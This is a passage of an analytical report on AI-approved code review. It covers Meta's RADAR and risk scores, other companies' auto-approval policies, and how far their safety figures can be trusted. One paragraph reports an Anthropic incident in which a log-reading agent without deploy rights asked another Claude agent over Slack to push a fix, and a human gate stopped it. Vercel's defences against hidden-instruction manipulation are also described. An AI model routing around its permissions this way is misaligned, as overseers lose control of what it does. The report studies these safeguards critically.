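A tier should reflect both how likely a change is to go wrong and how much a failure would affect. For example, a one-line edit to a settings file that every service reads will probably work, but if it doesn't, every service may fail. A long rewrite of an internal report may well contain a bug, but one that only three people ever see.

The simplest way to sort changes is by file path, and some smaller firms use paths to decide what an AI reviewer may approve. Such a rule is easy for engineers to understand, and it reflects how much damage a bad change could do fairly well if the team knows which folders matter. But it treats every change to a file alike, so correcting a comment in the payments code gets the same review as changing what customers pay.

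Another way is to compute a statistical score from features of the change and the record of past failures. *CCCE* (2026), a proposal for automated code maintenance, uses a weighted sum of six components, including gaps in the tests, the project's past failures, and blast radius, measured as the number of projects that depend on the code. In a weighted sum, low values can hide a high one. If the six weights were equal, a change with the largest possible blast radius and zeros elsewhere would score only 0.17 out of 1.

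A team can also have a language model judge what a change does. The model can recognize that an edit to the payments code only corrects a comment, which a path rule can't do. However, its judgment may be wrong and is harder to predict than the result of a path rule. RADAR combines all three methods, and a change normally has to pass each one.

### From code freezes to a risk score

Meta developed its risk score to decide which changes could go ahead at busy times of year. It used to *freeze* its code around holidays and major events, so engineers couldn't merge anything. Later, it asked an expert in each area to list the paths where changes were most likely to cause an outage, and held back only changes to those paths.

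*Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) checked the experts' lists against past incidents. The lists would have held back 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of those that caused incidents, modestly better than holding back the same number at random. A statistical model that held back the same number of changes would have caught 60.8%. Its strongest predictor was whether a change touched a file that had been involved in an earlier incident.

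Meta used this model during its winter 2023 freeze and held back 16% of changes. Engineers merged 42% more changes than in the previous winter, and incidents fell by 52%. Other things may have differed between the two winters, so the model may not have caused all of the improvement.

In the model, changes with more reviewers were also more likely to cause incidents. Mockus and colleagues explain that experienced engineers arrange extra review and testing where they already expect trouble, so the correlation doesn't show that reviewers cause outages. It is similarly easy to misread RADAR's results as showing that less review prevents outages, when the changes it approves were selected for being low-risk.

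The earlier model couldn't read the code itself, so Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, trained language models on past changes, labeled 1 if they had caused an incident and 0 if they hadn't. The probability that a model assigns to the label 1 for a new change is that change's *Diff Risk Score*. (Meta calls a pull request a diff.) They tested the models on 181,052 later changes in one part of the company, of which about one in 600 had caused an incident.

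| Share of changes flagged as riskiest | Incidents caught by the older statistical model | Incidents caught by the best language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

Meta (2025) reports that the risk score had 19 uses within the company by August 2025. During one major event in 2024, it allowed engineers to merge more than 10,000 changes that a code freeze would have blocked.

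It's less clear how well such scores work on code written by agents. Abreu and colleagues trained their models on changes from 2022 and early 2023, before coding agents were common, and warn that the models may need periodic retraining. The older statistical model also used the author's experience, such as how many changes the author had merged. That number means little if the author is an agent, or an engineer whose agent wrote the code. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a study at Prime Video, uses only features of the change itself, which avoids this problem. The paper says it does this to avoid sensitive data about developers and to cover new projects with no history.

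### What a risk score says about one change

In an example from Adams and colleagues, the score is meant to flag the riskiest 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then account for 60% of incidents but only 10% of changes, so their risk would be 60 ÷ 10, or 6 times the average. The other 90% of changes would account for 40% of incidents, so their risk would be 40 ÷ 90, or about 0.44 times the average. A flagged change would therefore be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one.

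Even so, most flagged changes cause no outage. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of Meta's changes that cause outages at about two in a thousand, or 200 out of 100,000. The score would flag 10,000 of those 100,000 changes, and 9,880 of the flagged changes would cause no outage. The 90,000 unflagged changes would include 80 that did.

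This makes the score hard to act on. An engineer whose change has a 1.2% chance of causing an outage may want to know what to fix, but Meta's review page may show only that the model "predicts high risk based on diff content". Liu and colleagues tried highlighting the two blocks of code that the model weighted most heavily. In changes that had caused outages, the highlights covered the lines responsible 53.85% of the time.

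The example's 60% is also better than any result in the table. At 42.3%, flagged changes would have 4.2 times the average risk, and the rest would have about 0.64 times the average.

RADAR uses the other end of the scale, because it looks for changes that are safe enough to skip human review. Its thresholds are percentiles, so P5 admits only the safest 5% of changes and P50 admits the safest half. In the 2024 test, the riskier half contained 88.5% of the incidents, so the safer half contained 11.5% and had about 23% of the average risk. At P50, the score therefore filters out much of the risk before an AI reviewer reads any changes.

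### How RADAR decides

Meta built RADAR because its reviewers were falling behind. Changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, and agents accounted for more than 80% of that increase. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

RADAR first sorts changes by who or what wrote them. Deterministic transformations are fixed bulk edits that Meta accepts as a whole, much as Google does. AI-generated transformations are also bulk edits, but a language model writes each one, so the results can vary. Runbook changes come from Meta's coding agent, RACER, which follows a *runbook*, a set of instructions for one type of task, such as removing unused code. All other changes come from human authors.

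| Source of the change | Vetting in advance | Risk score needed | AI review of each change | Track record and daily cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic transformation | Approval of the transformation | None | No | No |
| AI-generated transformation | Review of its configuration | P20 by default | Yes | No |
| Agent runbook | Admission to RADAR, runbook by runbook | P50 if on an approved list, otherwise P20 | Yes | Yes |
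| Human author | Role and on-call duty, plus 60 days' employment for interns | P5 by default | Yes | No |

A runbook qualifies only if, over the previous 60 days, its changes caused no incidents and people rarely reverted or rejected them. It must also have merged a minimum number of changes, which Adams and colleagues don't specify. The minimum matters because incidents are rare. A runbook whose changes were exactly as risky as the average change at Meta would still have about an 82% chance of merging 100 of them without an incident. Showing with 95% confidence that a runbook's changes are safer than average would take about 1,500 merges without an incident.

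Each runbook also has a daily cap of 10 to 2,000 automatic merges. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that work on sensitive code. It also excludes any runbook with certain words in its name, such as "test", so that agents don't alter the testing system without human oversight.

RADAR excludes open-source code, code that requires additional reviews, and code that falls under SOX, no matter who or what wrote it. A change like the payments company's new fee rounding would therefore still go to a person. These exclusions are RADAR's main protection against severe incidents, because the risk score estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident but not how bad it would be.

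If a change passes the exclusions and its score is low enough, an AI reviewer reads it. The reviewer looks for signs that the change is safe, such as removal of unused code, formatting, added tests or logging, and restructuring that doesn't alter behavior. It also looks for signs of risk, such as logic errors, security flaws, slower performance, large structural changes, and code that would take a lot of effort to review. If it finds any sign of risk, the change goes to a person. To approve a change, the reviewer must place every part of it in a safe category and report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

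Adams and colleagues don't report how often the reviewer is right when it gives an 8 or a 9, so the threshold of 8, though it sounds strict, doesn't correspond to any known error rate. They also say the reviewer can approve some changes to what the program does if it judges them correct and low-risk, which seems looser than the list of safe categories suggests.

After approval, changes from bots wait for a period that Meta can adjust, and a person can still reject them before they merge. This safeguard works only if someone looks at the changes during the wait. Adams and colleagues don't report how long the wait is or how many changes people stopped.

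Changes by human authors go through two stages. Those that pass the first can merge immediately, and a person reviews them afterwards. Those that also pass the second, stricter stage can skip that later review. The author can always choose to wait for a human review before merging.

RADAR chooses the path for a change based on who wrote it, but Manji's audit at Bashi AI showed that authorship can be hard to determine when agents use people's accounts. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have helped write changes credited to people. An agent's change under an engineer's name would be held to the stricter default threshold of P5, but it would not be subject to the 60-day record or the daily cap.

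Organizations within Meta can also choose their own thresholds. One relaxed its threshold for bots so much that the risk score has almost no effect, which leaves the AI reviewer as the main filter.

### One change through RADAR

In an invented example, a Meta dashboard lists a function that once drew a banner for a photo contest and now appears to be unused. An agent following a RACER runbook for removing unused code takes the task. It deletes the function and a line that imported it, runs the build and the tests, and submits the change.

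RADAR identifies the source as a runbook. This runbook has merged 1,800 changes in the past 60 days without an incident, people have rarely reverted or rejected its changes, and it hasn't reached its daily cap. The files aren't open source or subject to SOX, and they don't need extra reviewers.

The change's risk score is at the 31st percentile. It passes because its runbook is on the approved list, where the threshold is the 50th percentile (P50). The threshold for a newer runbook would be P20, so a person would have to review the same deletion.

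The AI reviewer classifies the change as removing unused code and tidying imports, both safe categories, and reports a confidence of 9. Nobody rejects the change during the delay, so it merges.

Suppose the function was still in use. A program looked up the function's name in a settings file while running, so a search for calls to the function found nothing. The tests might miss this, and the deletion would look fine to the AI reviewer. A colleague who had worked on the contest might remember the settings file, but RADAR wouldn't send them the change unless it failed a check.

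If the deletion caused an incident, the runbook would lose its clean record and RADAR would stop merging its changes automatically. But by then, RADAR might already have merged hundreds of the runbook's changes that day with the same oversight, which is a good reason for the daily cap.

### The results

By the time Adams and colleagues wrote their paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. At its peak, it reviewed 25,000 in a day. The changes it merged had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the incident rate of other changes.

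The paper doesn't break these results down by source, so they are weak evidence about agents in particular. RACER was merging only about 3,000 changes a week, far too few to account for most of the changes RADAR handled at its peak. Much of the rest may have come from fixed transformations and human authors.

It is also unclear which changes the rates cover. Adams and colleagues calculate them for all the changes RADAR reviewed, including 203,570 that it didn't merge. Some of those presumably merged later with a person's approval, and others may never have merged. A change that never merges can't cause an incident, so counting it makes the rate look lower. If all the incidents came from the 331,720 changes that RADAR merged, their incident rate would still be very low, at about 1/31 of the rate for other changes.

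Adams and colleagues also conclude that RADAR stayed safe when Meta relaxed a score threshold from P25 to P50. They can't establish this from the same overall revert and incident rates, which cover the whole period and aren't split into before and after. They report that RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes after Meta relaxed the threshold, but not what share it approved before.

The paper reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. Perhaps the median for human-reviewed changes was 330% longer than RADAR's, which would make the reduction about 77%, or 3.3 times as long, which would make it about 70%. The paper also reports a 35% fall in the median time that changes spent in review, which is mathematically possible.

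### Why the incident rates don't settle the question

The one-fiftieth figure doesn't show that AI review is as safe as human review, because RADAR only approves changes that it rates as unlikely to cause incidents. People review the rest, including the changes that RADAR rejected as too risky. The two groups would therefore have had different incident rates even if the same person had reviewed everything.

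The 2024 test of the risk score gives some idea of how large this effect could be. The safer half of the code changes had 0.23 times the average risk and the riskier half 1.77 times, nearly an eightfold difference. AI review did not cause this difference, because the changes date from 2023, when human review was standard at Meta. RADAR narrows the selection further by excluding sensitive code, and its AI reviewer favors kinds of change that rarely break anything, such as formatting and comments. These filters could plausibly account for the rest of the fiftyfold difference, although nobody has measured their combined effect.

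RADAR could even be making its changes more dangerous without the comparison showing it. Suppose that with human review, the same changes would have had one hundredth of the incident rate of other changes. RADAR's one fiftieth would still look excellent, but it would mean twice as many incidents as human review. Human review could equally have made no difference, or missed problems that the AI reviewer caught.

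The comparison group, the changes left to people, also becomes riskier on average whenever RADAR takes over more of the safest changes. RADAR's relative rate can therefore improve even if its own performance stays the same.

Selection for low incident risk explains the revert rate less easily. RADAR's advantage in reverts is threefold, much smaller than its advantage in incidents, possibly because the risk score was trained on incidents. It would then filter out changes that cause outages better than it filters out changes that are merely wrong or unwanted. Engineers may also revert a bot's work more readily than a colleague's.

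The most direct evidence on human review is in a footnote, which says that experts examined all the incidents and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". This presumably means they thought a human reviewer wouldn't have caught the problems. They probably examined few incidents. If other changes caused incidents at a rate of two in a thousand, one fiftieth of that rate would be one in 25,000, or about 21 incidents among the changes RADAR reviewed. It's also hard to judge in hindsight what a reviewer would have noticed, and Meta's experts were judging Meta's own system.

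Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign changes at random and that bugs can be fixed without anyone recording an incident, and they call the safety figures operational indicators. They conclude that automation can absorb routine review, which is a weaker claim than saying AI reviews as well as people do. In the abstract, however, they go further and say that automation can reduce bottlenecks "without compromising production safety".

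They mention another possible drawback, that engineers may learn less about one another's code when they review less of it. They write that a network analysis found the trade-off favorable so far, but give no figures from it.

### A fairer test

Meta could randomly send half of the changes that pass every RADAR check to human reviewers and let the other half merge automatically. The two groups would have a similar mix of risks. A comparison of their incidents should include every change assigned to each group, even those that reviewers send back, because review is partly meant to stop bad changes.

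Meta has run randomized trials of its review rules. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a five-week trial on 15,794 of the company's riskiest changes. About half, chosen at random, got an extra recommended reviewer and a warning before merging. Developers abandoned 13% more changes in that group, and 9.56% more changes ended up below the high-risk threshold. The trial measured comments, revisions and risk scores rather than incidents, so it showed that the extra reviewer and warning changed people's behavior but not that they prevented outages.

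A trial on RADAR's changes would have to be much larger because they so rarely cause incidents. If one change in 25,000 caused an incident, a standard calculation suggests that Meta would need nearly 600,000 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. RADAR could supply that many in about 11 weeks at its peak rate, but people would have to review nearly 600,000 changes, which is work Meta built RADAR to spare them.

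Two easier tests would answer part of the question. Meta could have people examine a random sample from both groups, without telling them how each change was approved, and count the defects. Defects are more common than incidents, so the sample could be far smaller. Meta could also compare changes just inside and just outside a score threshold. A change at the 49th percentile is about as risky as one at the 51st, but with a P50 threshold only the first can merge without a person's approval. This comparison would show little about changes far from the threshold, but it wouldn't add work for reviewers.

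The quickest way to test the AI reviewer would be to run it on past changes known to have caused outages. Meta records which changes triggered its incidents, so it could report how many the AI reviewer would have approved and how many of those would also have passed the other checks. This would measure the AI reviewer separately from the risk score, which the comparison of incident rates can't do, but Adams and colleagues report no such test.

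### PyTorch's version of RADAR

RADAR doesn't approve changes to open-source code, but PyTorch, the open-source machine-learning library that Meta started, has built its own version. PyTorch (2026) announced the plan in May and wrote that RADAR's approvals inside Meta "are good". By November, the new system, GreenLight, was letting an AI reviewer approve pull requests from PyTorch's maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

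PyTorch described the approach as "predicated on trust of the author" and said the aim wasn't to lower the standard for merging. Its plan limited automatic approval to maintainers who already had the right to approve changes to the files in question, which helps protect the project from malicious outsiders and from authors who don't know the code.

But trusting maintainers to approve other people's changes is different from letting them merge their own without a colleague's agreement. If a maintainer makes a mistake, or an attacker steals the maintainer's account, the AI reviewer may be the only check. Trust in the maintainer is also a weaker safeguard when an agent wrote the code, because the maintainer may know the files well without having read the change.

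## Company reports on letting AI approve changes

Meta described RADAR in a research paper. Most other companies that let AI approve code have explained their rules in engineering blog posts, which tend to give precise details of the rule and the time it saved but vaguer accounts of what went wrong afterwards.

### Mirage's path list

Mirage, a security company, explains its policy in *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore*. It uses a list of file paths to sort changes by risk. An AI reviewer may approve a low-risk change, but a high-risk one needs approval from a person who didn't write it. Changes to the list count as high-risk. Each week, people review all the merges that AI approved.

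Suppose the online shop adopts this policy and lists its login and receipts code as high-risk. Kim corrects a help page on Tuesday. The AI reviewer submits a formal approval, and the correction merges within minutes. On Friday a colleague reads it, along with everything else the AI reviewer approved that week. When Kim changes how long a login lasts, the AI reviewer can still comment, but Ruth, Omar or another colleague must approve the change.

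Suppose an agent opens a pull request that moves the receipts code to the low-risk group. If AI could approve that edit, the next change to how the shop rounds discounts could merge without any human approval. Mirage's rule about the list prevents this by not letting AI approve such an edit.

The shop would also need a default for files that nobody has classified. If they count as low-risk, new payment code that an agent puts in a new folder gets no human review. Treating them as high-risk is safer, but people then have to review more changes until someone classifies the files.

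The shop should also bar anyone who requested an agent's change from approving it. Otherwise Kim alone could request and approve an agent's change, as the engineer did with the payments company's fee rounding.

### Letting a model judge the risk

Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes how the web-hosting company uses a language model to decide which pull requests need human review. The repository holds the company's marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow and dashboards, and gets over 400 pull requests a week. The model reads each diff, title and description and labels the change HIGH or LOW risk. Changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure should be HIGH and need human review. Changes to styling, documentation, tests and switched-off features should be LOW, as should restructuring, and an agent approves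 these. Two fixed rules override the model: changes to 100 or more files are always HIGH, and changes to files with code owners always need human review.

In this process, the LOW label triggers the approval. Vercel doesn't describe a separate bug check that a change must pass first, so a badly written change to a button can be approved as easily as a good one if the tests pass.

The model is tuned to err toward HIGH, and it labels 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes that way. The remaining 7–8% are labeled LOW and can merge without human approval unless a code-owner rule applies. Some of these may be harmless edits to sensitive code. But the model also chooses LOW when it finds no evidence of risk in the diff, which is an odd default for a cautious system because a change often breaks code outside the diff.

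Vercel has thought harder than most companies about attempts to manipulate the model. It strips out invisible characters that could carry hidden instructions, gives the model no tools, and never automatically approves changes from untrusted authors. It says the worst a successful attack could do is get one low-risk change approved automatically. That seems too optimistic, since an attacker would try to get a dangerous change labeled low-risk.

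*AI is approving our pull requests* describes the AI reviewer at Intercom, a customer-service software company. The reviewer looks for bugs using sub-agents with separate tasks, including checking whether the diff matches its stated purpose, whether the logic is right, and whether the change is safe. The sub-agents also trace how a change affects code outside the diff. In a test on old pull requests, the reviewer flagged a one-line change to some text. Engineers thought this was a false alarm until they saw that the new wording contradicted a validation rule elsewhere. The reviewer evaluates 60% of pull requests and approves about a third of those, or 19.2% of the total. It refuses large changes, and engineers can always ask for a human review.

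Customer.io, which makes software for sending marketing messages, asks for more evidence as changes become more complex. According to Bates, in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, the system first measures how many lines, files and components a change touches, then raises the complexity rating if the change affects something sensitive, such as permissions. It considers tests, rollback plans and other reasons for confidence only after that, so good tests can't make a large change count as simple. Architectural and infrastructure changes go to a person however good the evidence is.

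Bates gives an example of a bug that tests wouldn't catch. A developer needed to send an outside service three facts about each inactive user, and used an existing data object that contained all three. The object also contained the user's full record, including name and email address, and the service would have stored everything it received. The code was tidy and the tests passed, but the AI reviewer traced the data and sent the change to a person.

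Companies disagree about limits on the size of changes. Ona, which sells coding agents, allows AI approval only for changes under 1,000 lines that don't touch database migrations, login and permission logic, infrastructure, message formats, or audit logging and monitoring. North argues that size is a poor measure of risk, since a twelve-line migration can lock a huge table and take a service down, while 3,000 lines of regenerated code may be harmless. Ona already excludes migrations from AI approval, and a size limit also keeps changes small enough to understand. North's company, Rewind, has a limit of around 10,000 lines for the same reason.

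Rewind also separates the models' judgment from the decision. More than a dozen AI reviewers report what they find, and a short conventional program applies fixed rules to the findings. North can therefore explain to an auditor why a change was eligible for approval, although the findings depend on the models.

In *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), the internet-infrastructure company Cloudflare describes a review system that leans toward approval. Up to seven specialized AI reviewers report to a coordinating model, which approves a change even with a few warnings if none of them threatens live systems. The system revokes its approval if several warnings form a risky pattern, and it blocks the merge if it finds a critical problem. A human reviewer can override the system by commenting "break glass". Cloudflare says the system doesn't replace human review, but doesn't state whether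 the system's approval alone is enough to merge.

Relying on Cloudflare's AI reviewers alone to approve changes would be risky. Cloudflare removes lock files from the diff before the reviewers see it, and the lock file is where a reader might have noticed the extra package in the malicious axios release. The reviewers also treat a finding as resolved if a developer replies "won't fix", and Cloudflare mentions no exception for critical findings.

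### What people keep

At Ona, a person always presses the merge button, which Stark (2026), in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*, calls the traceable approval event for SOC 2. Stark also explains that approval now arrives so quickly that engineers still have the change in mind and merge it immediately, so the person pressing the button is evidently often the author. This keeps someone answerable for the release but doesn't add a second person. North describes Rewind's similar rule for agent-written changes as preserving separation of duties. That rule keeps the AI from writing and releasing a change alone, but it wouldn't stop an engineer from releasing a change they had told the agent to write.

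Ona's stronger safeguard may be its control over the policy. Engineers can't declare their own changes low-risk, and the head of product design and engineering must approve any change to the criteria or the reviewer's instructions. Ona also treats replacing the AI model as a material change to the policy, which is sensible because a new model may produce a different result for the same diff.

Atomic Object's *Here's What I'm Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review* describes a client team that made an AI approval sufficient for every merge, which left human review voluntary. The developers agreed among themselves that people would still review changes to data models and APIs, that everyone would hear about all pull requests, and that the team would improve its unreliable tests.

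A couple of months later, Atomic Object's *Here’s What Happened When I Revisited Our Code Review Experiment* reported that most of these norms had lapsed within weeks. Developers stopped requesting human reviews even for the riskier changes, and the tests stayed a low priority. The AI reviewers caught bugs well, but team members lost track of one another's work and found it harder to offer help. The same developer found optional review more manageable on a smaller team that shared an office. This is one person's account and gives no defect rates, but it is a good argument for enforcing the rule in the merge gate, so that developers facing a deadline can't skip it as easily.

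Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* explains why the company, which sells software monitoring tools, doesn't let AI approve any changes yet. First, it wants written rules that a reviewer can check, access for the reviewer to design documents and tickets, fast tests, and a way to trace problems in live software to the pull request that caused them. It also wants people to know what is being released once they no longer approve it. Honeycomb points out that a company could report the same percentage as Intercom by simply approving every change under 20 lines, with much weaker checks.

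### Anthropic's tiers and the agent that asked for help

Anthropic has published more about its process than the other companies, in pieces by different teams. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* (August 2026), Clinton, its deputy security chief, writes that the company sorts its code by risk and reserves human review for regulated or critical parts, with strict human approval required for some entire codebases. Elsewhere, several AI reviewers, each with a narrow focus, examine each change. Clinton says these reviewers don't share blind spots but gives no data to support this. Anthropic logs every approval with the reasons for it, and people review a sample weighted toward riskier changes.

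A new AI reviewer starts in *shadow mode*, where it can comment but has no authority, and security staff try to get malicious changes past it. Vercel and Rewind also ran their systems without authority at first. Shadow mode lets a team see which changes the AI reviewer would have approved but a person rejected, without putting customers at risk.

The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gradually handed some of its code review over to AI, which took more than six months. In a July 2026 talk, transcribed in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu said that code owners still review every change to the core of the product by hand, while AI alone reviews many changes to its "outer layers". The team dropped human review for particular files once the AI reviewer was catching all the problems there. When a change caused an incident,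 the team added it to a test set that later versions of the reviewer have to pass. It also runs new models on this set before adopting them.

"All the problems" can only mean the problems somebody found. A bug that both the human reviewers and the AI reviewer missed wouldn't count against either if it caused no trouble.

An incident at Anthropic shows how an agent can get around a limit without breaking any rule that the software enforces. When an alert goes off, the agent involved reads the logs, looks for the cause and writes a report. It has permission to read production logs, write documents and post in company channels, but not to release a fix. After a model upgrade, it messaged on Slack another Claude agent that could write code and asked it to push a fix. Clinton reports that a human review gate stopped the change, as intended.

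Permission to post in a channel had seemed harmless, but it let the first agent indirectly do whatever the second one could. Clinton concludes that security teams should consider which other agents an agent can reach, and limit its access and actions instead of relying on its instructions. If the fix had been in a tier where an AI reviewer's approval was enough, a person might not have checked it. Tests that measure whether a new model finds bugs wouldn't necessarily show that it had become more likely to ask other agents for help.

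By October, the Claude Code team was openly trying to spend as little human time on review as possible without raising reverts or incidents, according to Wang (2026) in *How the Claude Code team does code review*. Reverts and incidents can be measured, but they don't show how well people understand the code or capture harm that takes longer to appear, such as a security flaw nobody has exploited yet. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that nobody on the team has a complete picture of the code, and that one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

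### The policies side by side

| Organization | What AI may approve | What stays with people | Checks after merging | Reported figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirage | Changes to low-risk paths | High-risk paths and the path list, with a non-author approving | People review every AI-approved merge weekly | "Most" pull requests need no human review |
| Vercel | Changes a model labels LOW | HIGH changes, code-owner files, changes to 100 or more files | Weekly tracking of reverts, rollbacks and labeling errors | 58% merged without a human reviewer; average merge time from 29 to 10.9 hours |
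| Intercom | Small changes that pass its sub-agents' review | Large changes and any review an engineer requests | The engineer who ships a change monitors it | 19.2% approved by AI |
| Customer.io | Changes with enough evidence for their complexity and risk | Architecture, infrastructure and breaking changes | None described | Over 60% approved by AI; median merge time from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes |
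| Ona | Changes that meet six criteria | All other approvals, and every merge | None described | Median wait for first approval from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes |
| Rewind | Changes that pass its AI reviewers and fixed rules | Sensitive paths, and merging agents' changes | Incidents linked to approvals; formal quarterly review | About 40% approved by AI |
| Cloudflare | Changes without serious findings, though perhaps not alone | "Break glass" override | Tracking of overrides | Overrides on 0.6% of 48,095 merge requests |
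| Honeycomb | Nothing | All approvals | Monitoring of live software | Incidents per quarter from about 18.5 to 53 |
| Anthropic | Changes to less critical code | Regulated and critical code | Logs of every approval; risk-weighted human sample | About a third of bugs behind past claude.ai incidents caught in hindsight |

### Reading every merge or a sample

Mirage is the only company in the table that has people read every AI-approved change after it merges. If authors don't review their own work, this gives each change a second reader. It also lets engineers learn what their colleagues are doing. The main weakness is delay, since a bad change that merges just after one review can run for nearly a week before anyone reads it. Reviewers may also be less careful when a change has already merged and seems to work.

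Reading every AI-approved change is also practical only on a modest scale. If the online shop merges 60 such changes a week and each takes five minutes to read, reading them all takes five hours a week. Anthropic (2026) reports more than 30,000 merges a day in September, up from about 2,500 in May. If AI approved half of them, reading those at the same speed would take 1,250 hours a day, and reading a 1% sample would take more than 12 hours a day.

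A random sample is mainly useful for measuring how often the AI reviewer makes mistakes. If people read 300 randomly chosen approvals and find no serious defect, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all approvals contain one that a reader would notice. A sample is much less useful for catching a particular bad change. If ten bad changes merge in a month and people read 5% of all merges, they have only about a 40% chance of seeing any of the ten.

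Anthropic weights its sample by risk, so that reviewers read more of the changes where a defect would do the most harm. A team might read half of the AI-approved changes to its more sensitive files and 2% of the rest. To estimate the total number of defects, it would then have to count each defect found in the sensitive files as about two and each one found elsewhere as about fifty.

The choice matters even more for fraud. An engineer who sneaks a dishonest change past the AI reviewer at Mirage should expect a colleague to see it within a week, while with a 2% sample probably nobody would. Clinton doesn't disclose Anthropic's sampling rate or what its reviewers have found. That information would be better evidence on AI approval than most of the figures in the table.

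Other companies check outcomes instead of reading the code. Rewind automatically flags incidents linked to changes that AI approved, and its quarterly review compares revert rates and samples the bot's comments. According to *AI Amplifies Your Existing Practices*, Honeycomb releases hourly, shipping about 70 pull requests on a typical workday and reverting one to three of them. A fix can go out within the hour, so a bad change doesn't stay live long once somebody notices it. None of this helps with a defect that causes no visible failure, such as a receipt that is wrong by a cent.

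### What the figures support

The evidence that AI approval saves time is fairly strong, because waits for approval had been long and fell abruptly. At Ona, the median time to a first approval fell from almost three hours to under four minutes. Ona also reports that its engineers merged about three times as many pull requests in the four weeks after the switch, but this figure probably overstates the gain. Stark writes that engineers began making smaller pull requests, because large ones were more likely to need a human reviewer. Splitting the same work into more pull requests would raise the count without producing more software. Ona also changed how it assigned reviewers at the same time.

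The evidence on safety is much weaker. In the most careful comparison, Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and two of the 513 that people reviewed. If review made no difference, both reverts would still fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time. The 513 changes, which Vercel calls a control group, also appear to be ones that people chose to review although they didn't have to, and engineers may have asked for help with changes they were unsure about.

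Vercel can reasonably conclude that skipping review didn't cause a disaster among these changes. Based on its figures, the revert rate for unreviewed low-risk changes was below about 0.6%, and it had decided in advance to stop the experiment if the overall rate exceeded 5.1%. There were also signs that reviewers used the time they saved to look more closely at high-risk changes. They raised security concerns on 27.2% of these, up from 6.3%, although the model's warning comments may have prompted some of the concerns. They still approved about 12% of high-risk changes with almost no review, the same share as before.

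Customer.io reports more than 500 AI-approved changes over three months without a production incident. If those changes were as risky as the average change at Meta, there would be about a 37% chance of no incidents in 500, so the record doesn't yet show that they are safer. North reported no reverts or incidents at Rewind, but had only two weeks of data. People agreed with 99% of the AI approvals they also reviewed, but people approve most pull requests, often without comment.

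Intercom's numbers are the most striking and the ones other companies quote most. It reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of human-written ones. For frontend changes, the rates were 0.22% and 2.00%. These figures compare AI and human authorship rather than AI and human approval, because people also approved many of the AI-written changes. Agents are involved in over 93% of Intercom's pull requests, so the changes that people still write may be unusually difficult. Honeycomb also warns of a selection effect in these figures, much like the one at Meta.

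Intercom reports no reverts in a pilot of AI approval that covered just over 100 pull requests. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, AI wrote and approved another 497. Intercom also reports that downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while its deployments doubled, but those figures cover a nine-month effort to double productivity, which included much more than AI approval.

Cloudflare is proudest that engineers used the "break glass" override only 288 times in a month. This suggests that the system rarely got in the way of urgent work, but a reviewer that approved almost everything would also have few overrides. Ona's engineers accepted 88% of its AI reviewer's comments. Like Anthropic's figures for Code Review, this percentage doesn't account for the bugs the reviewer missed.

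Companies also choose what to publish, and a team that tried AI approval and dropped it has little reason to write about it. Several of these firms sell related products. Ona ends its post by inviting readers to try its review product, Anthropic sells an AI reviewer and an approval tool, and Vercel used its own agent and AI gateway. The reports also aren't fully independent, because North, Clinton and Honeycomb all cite Intercom's results. The 19% figure appears in four places but comes from Intercom's data alone.

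### Outages that people approved

The companies' best defense of AI approval is that human approval was never very safe. At Vercel, more than half of human approvals came without a comment, and people approved 18% of pull requests in under five minutes. Only one rollback during Vercel's experiment involved an incident. It undid a change to how the site redirects visitors, which the model had labeled HIGH and a person had reviewed and approved. Intercom says people had approved every product change that caused its past outages.

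Intercom's observation shows that human approval doesn't guarantee safe code, but it doesn't show that an AI reviewer would have done better. If people approved every change, they necessarily approved every change that caused an outage, and the number of outages they prevented is unknown.

Anthropic has come closer to testing that. Clinton reports that the company's current automated processes would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. The figure is useful because those bugs reached customers. But it may be too high, because the Claude Code team uses past incidents to improve its reviewer, which should make the reviewer better at catching the bugs behind them.

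At Honeycomb, people still approve every change, but incidents have risen, from about 18.5 a quarter in 2024 to 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second. The average for those two quarters was about 2.3 times the 2024 level, while the number of merged pull requests was roughly 2.5 times its earlier level. Honeycomb attributes the rise to making far more changes, each about as likely to cause an incident as before. It has had no spectacular failure caused by AI, which it credits to safeguards that limit the damage from any one mistake. It no longer expects to keep the number of incidents flat.

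## Merges without human review in public repositories

Companies choose which figures to publish about their own reviews, but anyone can inspect the pull requests of a public project on GitHub. Several research groups have used these records to study who accepts agents' changes. Most of the groups rely on AIDev, a dataset of agents' pull requests, and particularly on the roughly 33,600 from projects with more than 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity on GitHub. Nearly all of these date from the spring and summer of 2025. A person merged almost all of the changes that were accepted, but most of the pull requests have no recorded human review.

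### Who merged the changes

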